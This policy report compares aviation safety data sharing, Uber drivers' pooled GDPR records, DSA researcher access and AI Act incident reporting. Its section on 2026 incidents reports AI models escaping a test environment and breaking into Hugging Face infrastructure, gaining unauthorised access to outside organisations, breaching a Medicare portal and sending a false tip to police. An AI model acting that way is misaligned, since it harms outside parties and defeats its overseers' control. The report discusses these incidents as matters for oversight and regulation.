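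*Introduction to Data4Safety (D4S)* (Kinders, 2025) describes how the agency protects the data. A contractor runs the system, which stores the data in Frankfurt. The rules forbid using the data for commercial gain or to inspect a particular organisation or person. A "rule of three" limits what the charts can show, apparently by hiding figures from fewer than three members. Without such a limit, if only two airlines used an airport, each could subtract its own figures from the total and learn the other's.

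By March 2025 the participating airlines had about 1,935 aircraft, or 29% of the commercial fleet in the agency's member countries. Ryanair, KLM and British Airways had joined, but the list of members did not include Lufthansa or Air France.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) requires people across the industry, including captains, engineers, controllers and ground handlers, to report dangerous events within 72 hours. Their employer then has another 72 hours to tell the national authority or the EU agency. If the employer identifies a safety risk when it analyses the event, it must send any preliminary results within 30 days of the original report and normally the final ones within three months.

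National authorities leave individuals' names out of their databases and copy the reports to a European Central Repository, which the Commission manages. Representatives of the authorities and accident investigators help oversee the reporting software, ECCAIRS 2, through a board that the Commission and EASA co-chair.

Regulators can see much more in this repository than in the voluntary pools. Reports still identify the aircraft and its operator, and every aviation safety regulator in the EU can search them. If an airline's response to a hazard is inadequate, the responsible authority must make sure it does more. Manufacturers, airlines and researchers can request limited extracts. Journalists and passenger groups are not on the list of eligible applicants, and the public gets only annual summaries and any anonymous reports a country chooses to publish.

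Authorities may not start proceedings over an honest mistake that they know about only from a report, unless national criminal law requires otherwise. Employers may not penalise staff because of what a report contains. These protections do not cover wilful misconduct or severe disregard of an obvious risk.

The regulation's preamble adds an incentive to report. Suppose a captain and an engineer both have a duty to report the same fault. If the captain deliberately fails to report it and the engineer's report names the captain, the captain should lose protection. But reporting does not remove every legal risk, because injured passengers may still be able to sue under national law.

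### A hazard near Washington's airport

Collecting reports does not guarantee that anyone will act on them. Helicopter Route 4 followed the Potomac River past Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, close to the path of planes landing on runway 33. The Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation* recounts that a plane once came within 200 feet of a helicopter and had to abort its landing. The near miss led to a working group on helicopter traffic, which recommended moving or removing the route, but the FAA did neither.

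On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter on Route 4 collided with a passenger jet, killing all 67 people on board the two aircraft. In March the NTSB urged the FAA to ban helicopters from that stretch of the route when planes were using the runway. The FAA closed the stretch and issued an interim rule in January 2026.

According to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*, the FAA already had data showing repeated close encounters but did not analyse it properly or act in time. The army had no programme for monitoring flight data from helicopters near major airports and took little part in safety reporting, although its helicopters routinely flew above the route's altitude limit. FedScoop reports that the army was unaware of some of the risks.

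A data-sharing body could help with the army's problem by requiring the army to record and submit flight data. The FAA's failure would be harder to fix, because the FAA had the evidence and the power to close the route.

Better sharing might still not have prevented the collision. The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the absence of effective data sharing as one of several contributing factors, while the main causes include the position of the route and heavy reliance on pilots to see and avoid each other. Homendy (2026), the NTSB's chair, told Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that one controller had 12 aircraft on his frequency. When he instructed the helicopter crew to pass behind the jet, they missed the key words because someone on board was pressing a radio button. No analyst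 could have predicted the missed instruction, but records of earlier encounters could have shown how little room for error the route left.

The NTSB's summary does not mention ASIAS, so it is not evidence that the pool failed. But one of the new recommendations departs from the confidential approach. The NTSB wants the FAA to define a close encounter objectively and publish a database of where such encounters happen. Outsiders could then notice if the FAA ignored a dangerous pattern.

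### Has sharing made flying safer?

The strongest claims come from people involved in the schemes. McCollum's *Pioneering Partnership Celebrates 15 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety* credits ASIAS with helping to improve American air safety dramatically, but the article comes from MITRE, which operates the programme.

Accident statistics are harder to interpret. US airlines had 569 accidents in the 18 years to 2000 and 564 in the next 17, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. The rate of accidents that caused serious injuries fell by a quarter, from 0.117 to 0.088 per 100,000 flight hours. But ASIAS started six years into the second period, and aircraft, training and warning systems also changed, so comparing the two periods cannot separate the effect of ASIAS from the effects of those changes.

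Flying had also become much safer before anyone pooled flight data on this scale. About as many people died in air transport crashes each year in the 2010s as in the 1930s, despite an enormous increase in traffic (*Number of Yearly Fatalities due to Air Transport Crashes, 1918-2021*, The Geography of Transport Systems).

European figures also leave it unclear whether reporting reduces accidents. The EU adopted an earlier law on reporting in 2003, but according to the preamble to the 2014 regulation, the rate of fatal accidents had stayed fairly constant over the previous decade. Reporting may have had little effect, or it may have stopped the rate from rising as traffic grew.

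Planes, vehicles or people have been entering runways without permission more often than before the pandemic, even after allowing for the number of flights. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS) Addendum to Volume I (2023-2025)* (2025) describes a team that is studying why. Incident reports have at least drawn attention to the problem, though part of the increase could be because people are more willing to report.

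A more convincing test would follow one safety measure at a time. The FAA uses ASIAS data to check whether a measure has had its intended effect. Suppose pilots at one airport received new landing instructions in June. If unstable landings then fell there but not at similar airports, the instructions probably helped. The pool would have helped too if its data had revealed the problem or shown which solution to try.

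The evidence on accident investigation is also weaker than it can appear. Stein and colleagues write that transport safety boards have sharply reduced deaths, but only in high-income countries. They cite *The National Transportation Safety Board* (Fielding, Lo and Yang, 2010), which calls the American board "remarkably effective" when regulators and industry adopt its recommendations. The paper's abstract discusses only that board, so it cannot support the claim that the benefit is limited to high-income countries.

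Other sources disagree about whether aviation safety has improved in poorer countries. The Geography of Transport Systems says that it has improved in both low-income and high-income regions, although accident rates remain higher in low-income ones. An earlier article from the Flight Safety Foundation found that the least developed countries were not improving and were falling behind the rest. The two sources may cover different periods and groups of countries. Neither separates the effect of safety boards from the effects of other differences, such as the age of aircraft or the number of inspectors, so the claim that boards work only in rich countries remains unproven.

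The evidence that the NTSB has helped in the United States is stronger. Vascik, Oye and McCray (2014), in *A Case Study of Planned Adaptation in Aviation*, also conclude that it contributed to the fall in airline accidents and deaths by creating a rigorous process for updating safety standards. But the model may not transfer easily. Bennear (2014), in *Role of Independent Investigatory Agencies in Crises*, asked why the NTSB had succeeded while the CSB, which investigates chemical accidents, had faltered.

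### Why airlines volunteer

Airlines gain from each other's reports because dangerous faults are rare. Suppose a fault appears once in a million flights, and 20 airlines each make 100,000 flights a year. A single airline would see it about once in ten years and might dismiss it as bad luck. If the airlines pooled their reports, they would see it about twice a year and could look for a common cause.

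An airline can also suffer from a rival's accident, because passengers may become afraid of flying and regulators may ground an aircraft type that both airlines use. Sharing does an airline little harm, since competitors cannot open its data, and the airline would lose something if the pool excluded it. Graef and Prüfer's condition for voluntary compliance can therefore hold for an airline, though it fails for Google.

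Experience of pooling data may also matter. Companies with private aircraft could join ASIAS at minimal cost and under tight security, but AeroSafety World (2015) traces their willingness to earlier work on combining flight data, done about 15 years before. Only 15 companies had joined by August 2015. About three years later, Mark reported 88 such companies, alongside 47 airlines, in *NBAA Encourages Members to Participate in Safety Data Sharing*. Commercial rivalry is not the only obstacle, since the army had no competitors and still took little part.

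Some organisations that use AI are in a similar position to airlines. If criminals find a way to hijack an AI agent that many banks use, each bank benefits from hearing about the first attack. But an insurer whose software wrongly rejects claims has much less reason to share the evidence, because its customers bear the loss.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Serious failures in aviation are rare, but mistakes in routine AI decisions may be common. If a CV-screening program wrongly rejects 1% of 50,000 applicants, one employer has 500 cases to study. These mistakes are harder to recognise, though, because a recruiter usually cannot tell from one rejection that the program was wrong, while a pilot knows at once that a helicopter has passed too close. Staff reports would therefore miss many AI failures, and an overseer would rely more on automatic logs, the equivalent of flight-recorder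 data. Aviation is a closer model for AI failures that are rare and obvious, such as an agent deleting a company's customer records.

Common definitions would also be harder to agree on for AI than for aviation. EU law defines an aviation occurrence as a safety-related event that endangers an aircraft or a person, or could do so if not corrected. Authorities record these events using compatible software and a shared international vocabulary. Stein and colleagues list the difficulty of deciding what counts as an AI incident among the drawbacks of reporting. Aviation has not fully solved this problem either, since the NTSB was still asking in 2026 for an objective definition of a close encounter. But the distance between aircraft can at least be measured, while people may disagree about whether a rejection was unfair. A data-sharing body could begin with events that are easier to count, such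 as successful appeals, decisions staff overruled and actions an agent took without permission.

The number and variety of organisations using AI is probably a bigger obstacle. Data4Safety had 14 airlines in March 2025, and they fly similar aircraft under similar rules. Hospitals, banks, schools and small shops all use AI systems, and many of them have no safety department. Even in aviation, EASA finds that some national authorities struggle to recruit and keep competent inspectors. An AI scheme could start with one kind of product in one industry, such as software for assessing insurance claims. It could also collect some data from the few companies that supply AI models to many others, much as Airbus and Boeing take part in Data4Safety. However, those suppliers would not know what each customer did with the results.

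AI also changes faster than aircraft. An aircraft type may fly for decades, so a report about a faulty part can prevent accidents years later. An AI supplier can alter a model overnight, and might replace it before an investigation on aviation's three-month timetable had finished. Reports would have to record the exact model version and the instructions it had received, and urgent warnings would have to go out before the full analysis was ready. Lessons about people may last longer, because clerks who accept almost everything a program recommends may well do the same with its replacement.

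## Workers and researchers who examine a company's algorithms from outside

Airlines share safety data partly because they benefit from it. Uber has little to gain from letting outsiders study how it pays its drivers, so some British drivers used data protection law to get their own records and pooled them. EU law also lets researchers request internal data from the largest online platforms, but by September 2026 the authorities had not approved any requests.

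### How drivers got their records

For years Uber kept a fixed share of each fare in the UK, at first 20% and later 25%. In 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing, which sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for every trip. Drivers could no longer see what the passenger had paid, and Uber forbade them to ask.

The GDPR lets people ask a company for a copy of the data it holds about them, and the UK kept this right after leaving the EU. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that campaigns for gig workers, makes these requests for drivers who have signed an authorisation. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) analyses records volunteered by 258 drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

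The records were hard to use. Uber's reply to each driver typically contained 40 to 45 files, with no trip number linking payments to journeys, so the Oxford researchers had to match them by time. For a year from February 2022, the files did not include what passengers had paid. Before the researchers received the pooled data, software removed names and replaced each driver's identity number with a code that only the driver or Worker Info Exchange could trace back.

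Drivers have also had to go to court to get their data from Uber. TaxiPoint's *Gig economy workers score historic digital rights victory* reports that a Dutch court rejected Uber's argument that drivers who asked for their data collectively were abusing their rights. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that trade secrets did not justify withholding information needed to explain an algorithm's decisions, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). Six months later a court found that Uber had not complied and ordered it to pay €584,000 to drivers whom its algorithms had dismissed, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay.

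### What the records showed

Fifteen drivers met the researchers to discuss what to measure. One of their concerns was how to define working time. Uber counts only the time between accepting a trip and dropping off the passenger, whereas an employment tribunal had also counted the time drivers spend logged in and waiting. The study used both definitions and compared the year before dynamic pricing with the year after. The pay figures below are adjusted for inflation but do not deduct drivers' costs, such as fuel and insurance.

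| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour, including waiting | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Pay per hour, excluding waiting | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's average share of the fare | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's median share of the fare | 25% | 29% |

Hourly pay fell by 14% if waiting counts as work, but by only 3% if it does not. Most of the loss therefore came from longer waits, which the researchers would have missed if they had accepted Uber's definition of working time.

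Uber's share of the fare now varies widely. On some trips the company keeps more than half, and on others it pays the driver more than the passenger paid. The average share stayed at 25%, but Binns and colleagues found that Uber tends to keep a larger share of expensive fares, so it can earn more without the average changing. For example, if Uber keeps 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £30 fare, its average share is 25%, but it has kept £13 out of £40, or nearly a third. The researchers estimate that after the change, the amount Uber kept per hour of driving, before its other costs, was 38% higher than between 2020 and early 2022.

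Drivers also complained that they could no longer guess what a trip would pay. Binns and colleagues tested this by training statistical models on one year's trips to predict pay in another year. A perfect prediction scores 1, and a score below 0 is worse than guessing the average every time. Models trained on 2021 data scored 0.84 for 2022, but those trained on 2022 data scored −54 for 2023. The researchers conclude that dynamic pricing made drivers' experience much less useful.

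The score of −54 may be due more to unstable models, or to the changes Uber made to its records in 2022, than to the new prices. In the same study, models trained on trips from 2017 and from 2019 both scored 0.83 for 2024, well after the new system began.

### Uber's answer and the limits of the sample

Uber told the BBC that it did not recognise the study's figures and that some of the claims were "totally false" (BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline*). It said that drivers see what a trip will pay before they accept it, and that the percentage it keeps, averaged over a week, has been stable for several years.

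Part of this disagreement is about definitions. When Uber calculates its weekly percentage, it subtracts discounts for passengers and fees such as London's congestion charge. The researchers subtracted neither. They regarded the full fare as Uber's real valuation of the trip, and they could not link the fees to particular journeys. Both sets of figures could be correct, and someone with all of Uber's records could calculate the percentage both ways.

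The sample is a bigger problem, because these drivers had chosen to sign up with a group that campaigns against Uber and may have been unhappier than most. They were similar to other drivers in sex and slightly younger, but that is little help in judging whether their pay was typical. The sample's size is less of a concern, since researchers could learn a good deal about Uber's drivers in the UK, who number about 100,000, from 258 chosen at random.

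The effect of self-selection can be estimated for one result. Of the 114 drivers who worked throughout the year before and the year after the change, 93 (82%) earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. If drivers whose pay fell were three times as likely to volunteer as the others, the true figure would be about 60%. It would drop to half only if they were almost four and a half times as likely. The finding that most long-standing drivers earned less per hour is therefore fairly robust, though the size of the majority is uncertain. The result also leaves out people who stopped driving for Uber and those who started later.

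Binns and colleagues acknowledge that their study cannot show how much of the change dynamic pricing caused. Drivers told them that Uber had recruited many new drivers, which would lengthen everyone's waits under any pricing system. Dynamic pricing reached London in February 2023 and the rest of the country by that summer, so an investigator with Uber's full records might be able to separate the two explanations by comparing cities that had switched with cities that had not. The researchers could not do this well because Uber never published the dates and most of the drivers they studied worked in London.

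Despite these limits, the TUC, Britain's trade union federation, calls the study the most comprehensive evidence on dynamic pay in the country. That is a fair description, but the study's data come from roughly one driver in 400, which shows how little evidence others have.

### From evidence to penalties

Worker Info Exchange could publish its findings, but it could not order Uber to change anything. For that, drivers have needed regulators and courts, which are slow. In 2020 a French human rights group complained to the French data protection authority on behalf of more than 170 drivers. As a result, the Dutch authority, in cooperation with the French one, fined Uber almost €825 million in August 2026 (CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026)). The Dutch authority found that Uber had used automated systems to deactivate drivers' accounts without telling them enough about it. Sterling's *Dutch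 regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* describes the fine as the second-largest under the GDPR so far and reports that Uber will appeal.

That case did not concern pay, but in September 2026 Worker Info Exchange's international arm took Uber's pay system to the Amsterdam District Court, in a claim relating to about 241,000 drivers. TaxiPoint reports that the claim covers seven countries and alleges that the system makes automated decisions that break the GDPR. Drivers say that Uber learns the lowest pay each will accept and offers different people different amounts for the same job. Uber denies adjusting its offers to an individual driver's behaviour, according to the Irish Examiner's *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm*.

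A pool like the Oxford one could not easily settle this dispute. The simplest test is to find drivers who received different offers for the same trip, but a pool of 258 people out of 100,000 would rarely include two such drivers. Uber's own records would contain many of these cases.

### What Article 40 lets regulators and researchers demand

The Digital Services Act avoids the problem of volunteers by letting regulators get data directly from the company. Article 40 applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission, or the regulator in the country where the company is established, can demand any data it needs to check that the company is obeying the Act, and can require the company to explain how its algorithms work.

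Researchers have two routes. They can ask a company directly for data that is already public, such as posts and the number of times people shared them. For internal data, they need the help of a Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority responsible for the Act. The procedure has four steps:

1. The researcher applies through an EU website, either to the coordinator in their own country or to the one where the platform is established.
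2. A coordinator in the researcher's own country makes an initial assessment and passes the application on.
3. The coordinator where the platform is established decides whether the researcher qualifies and, if so, sends the company a formal request.
4. The company provides access. It can ask for changes if it does not have the data or if access would seriously endanger security or trade secrets.

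The website handles only the paperwork, not the data. Like Finland's permit authority, the coordinators decide who may use data, but unlike that authority, they do not collect or combine it.

Applicants must belong to a research institution, be independent of commercial interests and study a "systemic risk", such as harm to children or to elections. They must have a plan for protecting the data and show that they cannot get it another way. They do not have to be based in the EU. Researchers studying several platforms must apply separately for each, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), which summarises a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS.

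### The first year of applications

The procedure opened in October 2025. By 19 May 2026 the coordinators had received 49 applications, mostly for data from social media companies (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). The topics included illegal content, advertising and AI features. A Commission official said at the time that no researcher had yet obtained access (Brandstätter, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026). Four months later the coordinators had still not approved any applications, according to Bruns.

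Findata made 265 decisions in its first year, which many Finnish researchers thought was slow. Comparing that with 49 applications in most of a year is somewhat unfair, because Findata mostly dealt with public bodies whose registers researchers had used for decades, whereas platforms had lobbied against giving researchers any access. Still, 49 is a small number for that much time.

One reason may be that the Irish coordinator handles the great majority of platforms, a bottleneck that can also arise under the GDPR. Bruns also describes several rounds of questions before a coordinator will consider approving an application.

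Researchers have to describe the data they request without having seen it. Cen and colleagues found a similar Catch-22 in court cases. The Act's rules require platforms to publish catalogues of their data, but Weller found that these have been superficial so far. Applicants can learn from each other's failures if they publish them, as Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) did in *If at first you don't succeed* after a coordinator rejected their request.

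The route to public data has produced more results, partly because researchers and the Commission have acted to enforce access. The Commission fined X €40 million for obstructing this kind of access, for example by applying the eligibility rules too narrowly and forbidding researchers to collect data from the site themselves (Tech Policy Press' *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access*). In a separate case, a court confirmed that researchers have a right to public data and can enforce it where they are based (Tech Policy Press' *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*). However, researchers can learn little from public posts about the algorithm that decides who sees them.

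Article 40 now also covers ChatGPT, which the Commission added to its list in August 2026. The Commission classed it as a search engine (Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*) because the Act has no category for AI systems. Researchers could therefore ask for internal records of, say, how ChatGPT answers questions about elections. The Act would not help them study an employer's CV-screening software or a hospital's diagnostic model, because neither is a platform with 45 million users.

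### Cooperatives, trusts and the Data Governance Act

University researchers can study workers' problems, but they do not answer to workers. Several kinds of organisation would give the people in the data more control. Mendonça, Di Marzo and Abdennadher (2025), in *Data Cooperatives*, distinguish three that matter here:

- A data cooperative belongs to the people who contribute data, who usually have one vote each.
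- A data trust puts trustees in charge, and they must act in the contributors' interests.
- A data union bargains with companies over the terms on which its members provide data.

Worker Info Exchange holds data on drivers' behalf, like a trust, and confronts the company, like a union, so it does not fit neatly into any of these categories.

The EU's Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023, gave such organisations a legal form. It regulates "data intermediation services", which help people or companies share data voluntarily, and it names data cooperatives as one type. An intermediary must notify a national authority and run the service through a separate legal entity, and it may not use the data for its own purposes. If it serves individuals, it must act in their best interests. Non-profit bodies that collect donated data for research and other public purposes can register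 separately as "data altruism organisations".

Few organisations registered under either heading in the first two years. The legal form gives contributors some reassurance, but it doesn't give an intermediary the power to demand data. A drivers' cooperative that registered would still have to send Uber the same access requests and wait for the same untidy files.

The EU may soon loosen these rules. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws. It would repeal the Data Governance Act and move a lighter version of it into the Data Act. Registration would become voluntary for intermediaries, and they would no longer need a separate legal entity. This would make a cooperative cheaper to run, but drivers would have less assurance that an unregistered intermediary was neutral.

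The old rules still applied in late October 2026. Member states had agreed their position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), and negotiations with the European Parliament came next (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Berjon argues in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security* that a few of the proposals on data would simplify matters, but more would work against the package's own aims.

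Another part of the package could do more damage to worker data pools. The Commission proposed letting companies refuse access requests from people who abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. Uber has already argued in court that collective requests are an abuse, and the new wording would strengthen that argument. Drivers want their data to challenge their pay and dismissals, and a company could easily present this as a purpose other than data protection. *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026) reports that a study by the European Trade Union Institute concludes the proposal would weaken employees' data rights.

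### Should the people affected run the body themselves?

The best argument for a member-run body is that it will ask questions that matter to its members. The Uber study measured waiting time because drivers cared about it, and waiting turned out to explain most of the fall in pay. Drivers also checked what the fields in Uber's files meant, and could compare the recorded fares with what passengers had told them. People may also be more willing to hand over years of detailed location records to an organisation they control, or at least trust, than to a regulator.

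However, members' interests can differ, so an overseer who is loyal to the people affected still has to decide whose interests to put first. The 21 drivers who earned more after the change might not want Uber to abandon dynamic pricing, and a cooperative that gives each member one vote would probably side with the other 93.

Funding is a constant difficulty. Worker Info Exchange relied on charities such as the Open Society Foundation and Trust for London, and the Oxford researchers had university funding. A cooperative could instead sell access to its data, but would then have a reason to please the buyers. Mendonça and colleagues also list coordination, growth and keeping members involved among data cooperatives' main problems.

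Growth is especially hard when people can benefit without joining. If the evidence from 258 drivers leads to higher pay, the other 99,742 will get it too. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) identifies this free-riding as a risk for any collectively governed AI resource. The paper draws on Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage fisheries, forests and irrigation systems without private owners or state control. The arrangements that lasted tended to have clear limits on who could use the resource, monitors who answered to the users, and penalties that increased with the seriousness of the offence.

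A drivers' cooperative has weaker sanctions than a fishing village, which can stop a member from fishing. The cooperative can expel a member who misuses the data pool, but that person loses little, because published findings help every driver. It may also struggle to find out what happens to the data after it has given a copy to researchers or lawyers. It has even less power over Uber, which is not a member and would welcome the pool's closure.

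A public authority could require Uber to hand over the records of every trip, including those of drivers who never volunteered, while drivers' representatives helped to choose what to measure and saw the results. Someone would still have to choose the representatives, and if the only candidates are the few drivers with the time and anger to take part, the authority's questions may still reflect the concerns of an unrepresentative minority, even though its data are complete.

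## Incident reports and shared monitoring data for AI systems

British drivers had to request their records from Uber individually and then make sense of whatever files it sent. For the most serious AI failures, the EU's AI Act instead requires companies to tell a public authority what went wrong. This is already a limited form of data sharing for oversight, though much of it has no practical effect yet.

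### Who has to report, and by when

Under the Act, a provider is the company that puts a system or model on the market under its own name. The Act places separate duties on providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens CVs, and on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most powerful models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

| | High-risk systems | General-purpose models with systemic risk |
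|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Provider, alerted if necessary by the organisation using the system | Provider |
| To whom | Authority in the country where the incident happened, or the EU's AI Office | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 10 after a death and 2 for the most disruptive incidents | "Without undue delay" |
| Effective from | December 2027 or August 2028 | August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 |

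Article 73 of the Act sets the deadlines for high-risk systems. *EU AI Act Serious Incident Reporting*, a practical guide for companies, summarises the article. A provider can send an incomplete report first and add the rest later. Meanwhile, it must investigate without changing the system in ways that could hide the cause.

act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes Article 55, which sets the vaguer deadline for general-purpose models. The Commission published a form for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models is more precise, giving a provider five days to send a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach.

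This year's amendments to the European Union's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk, but not the reporting duty in Article 73. That duty has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it seems to cover no systems yet, because none will count as high-risk until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as lifts and medical devices. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the same dates.

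Many systems could escape the duty even then. If a system is already on the market when the rules start, they will cover it only once its design changes significantly. An employer could keep using a CV-screening program from 2026 for years, and its provider might never have to report an incident. Frequent software updates will probably bring many such programs under the rules, but providers may argue about which updates are significant. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

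### Where a report goes next

A national authority that receives a report must notify the Commission. If the incident may have breached fundamental rights, the authority must also tell the national bodies that protect those rights, such as an equality commission.

Since July, the law has required some reports to go straight to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act. These are reports from companies that built both the high-risk system and the general-purpose model it is based on, and reports about AI in very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities remain responsible for several sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure and the courts.

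Suppose an American developer sells CV-screening software built on its own model, and the software rejects older applicants in Portugal because of their age. The developer's legal representative is in Ireland. The developer reports to the AI Office, which must pass the relevant information to the Irish authority. The amendment does not require the AI Office to tell the Portuguese authority. But if a Portuguese company had built similar software on the same model, it would have reported to the Portuguese authority. Two reports about the same underlying fault could therefore go first to different authorities, and someone would have to notice the connection.

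The AI Board, which consists of representatives of the member states, mainly advises and coordinates, and it does not receive individual reports under the Act. At its November meeting, national authorities compared their experience of supervising the market, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

The amendments also bar the AI Office from using the information it collects about the systems it supervises for anything other than the purposes of the AI Act. According to the preamble, authorities can use it to enforce the Digital Services Act only if the company agrees. ChatGPT now falls under both laws, so evidence that OpenAI supplied under one might be unavailable under the other, even though the Commission enforces both.

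Within these limits, the AI Office has powers that the data-sharing bodies in Finland and aviation lack. It can enter a company's premises in the EU, order the company to preserve data and explain its systems, and require it to correct a breach. If a national authority suspects a company the Office supervises, it can ask the Office to investigate. The Office then has up to four months to say whether it will.

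### What the incidents of 2026 exposed

In July, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI disclosed this to the public and to the AI Office, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026). Separately, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

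In Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI made no formal report about another incident, known as RubyGems. The AI Office knew of the incident anyway and was in contact with the company. It is uncertain whether OpenAI had to report it, because the Act does not make clear how severe an incident must be to require a report.

Governments outside the EU waited longer to hear about incidents. In June an OpenAI agent breached a portal for data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not hear about it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". In July an Anthropic model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police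 website about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police had the tip marked as spam but objected that the company took two months to detect and report it.

A 15-day deadline might not have made either company report faster, because the period starts only when a provider becomes aware of the incident. A company that notices on day 58 that its agent sent a false tip on day 1, and reports it on day 60, has met the deadline. Better monitoring of what agents do would shorten such delays more than a stricter reporting rule would.

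The false tip would probably not have counted as a serious incident, since nobody died and no infrastructure failed. Yet the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) says that reporting should provide early warning of harmful patterns. A law that requires reports only after serious harm is poorly suited to that aim. If ten developers each had one agent that sent a false tip to the police, the authorities might never learn of the pattern. The aviation rules cover events that could have endangered someone, so a regulator can act on near misses before a crash.

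Companies also find the definition of a serious incident hard to apply. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of its terms vague or undefined. In *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, Latham & Watkins expected final guidance to apply from August 2026, but none seems to have appeared. A cautious company might report trivial faults while a less cautious one failed to report serious ones, so the number of reports would be a poor guide to which company had the safer system.

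### Does the Act cover a model that escapes from a test?

The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model or system goes on the market. Constantin reports that some lawyers argue this exemption covers the tests from which the agents escaped. If they are right, the Commission may have little power over these incidents or over the in-house use of AI, which Kwon and Casper found is where regulators know least.

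Andrš (2026) disagrees, warning companies in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* not to assume that a model they never release is outside the Act. Herbosch and Bastians take a middle position, arguing that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that future incidents may not be reportable.

The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. This wording leaves it unclear whether the exemption applies when an agent breaks into another company's computers during a test, because the agent affects the real world but its developer did not intend to test it there. Under a strict reading, if a company tested two models and both escaped in the same way, it might have to report only the one it had already released, even though people whose systems were attacked would have the same interest in an investigation in either case.

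The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In such requests, the Office has asked how companies monitor the use of their models, what outside evaluations they allow, and whether the models run in environments they cannot escape. Constantin, citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), writes that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found the documents insufficient.

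In November the Commission went back to both companies to ask how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. A routine reporting system would already have supplied these basic facts. As of 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It may open formal investigations in December, though the decision could slip into January, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Faisal (2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). The companies could face fines of up to 3% of their annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

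### Five ways to share more

Several proposals would give overseers more than reports of the worst failures. They differ in what data would be shared, who would hold it and who could act on it.

| Proposal | Data | Holder | Who could act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked monitoring | How much people use AI systems, for what, and with what effects | A government body | Regulators and other parts of government |
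| Sharing along the supply chain | Technical information about models, tools and services | The provider of the finished system | The provider, and authorities that request the information |
| Monitoring of agents that interact | Matching logs from each organisation | A shared platform or an intermediary | The platform and the organisations using it |
| Joint work by regulators | Incident reports and system documentation | National authorities | Each authority under its own law |
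| A European AI agency | Reports and monitoring data from every member state | The agency | The agency or national authorities |

Stein and colleagues argued for linked monitoring in 2024. Incident reports alone do not show how risky a system is, because a widely used system will have more incidents than a rarely used one of the same quality. Suppose an authority receives 40 reports about a CV-screening program that assessed 2 million applications, and 15 about another that assessed 100,000. The first program has 20 reports per million applications and the second has 150, a rate more than seven times as high.

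To calculate such rates, a government would need data from several companies. Besides use by industry and purpose, Stein and colleagues suggest collecting total use, use by region, how many minutes a model was unavailable each month, and how often applications let the AI use tools such as a web browser. Britain's Office for National Statistics offers a possible legal model because it can already compel businesses to answer surveys. It also receives combined data from payment companies.

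Some use would go unrecorded, because anyone can run a model with freely downloadable weights on their own computers, and a government would struggle to collect data from thousands of small operators. Published figures on use in each industry could also show a company's rivals where it had few customers. A monitoring body could withhold those figures from the public and still use them to calculate incident rates.

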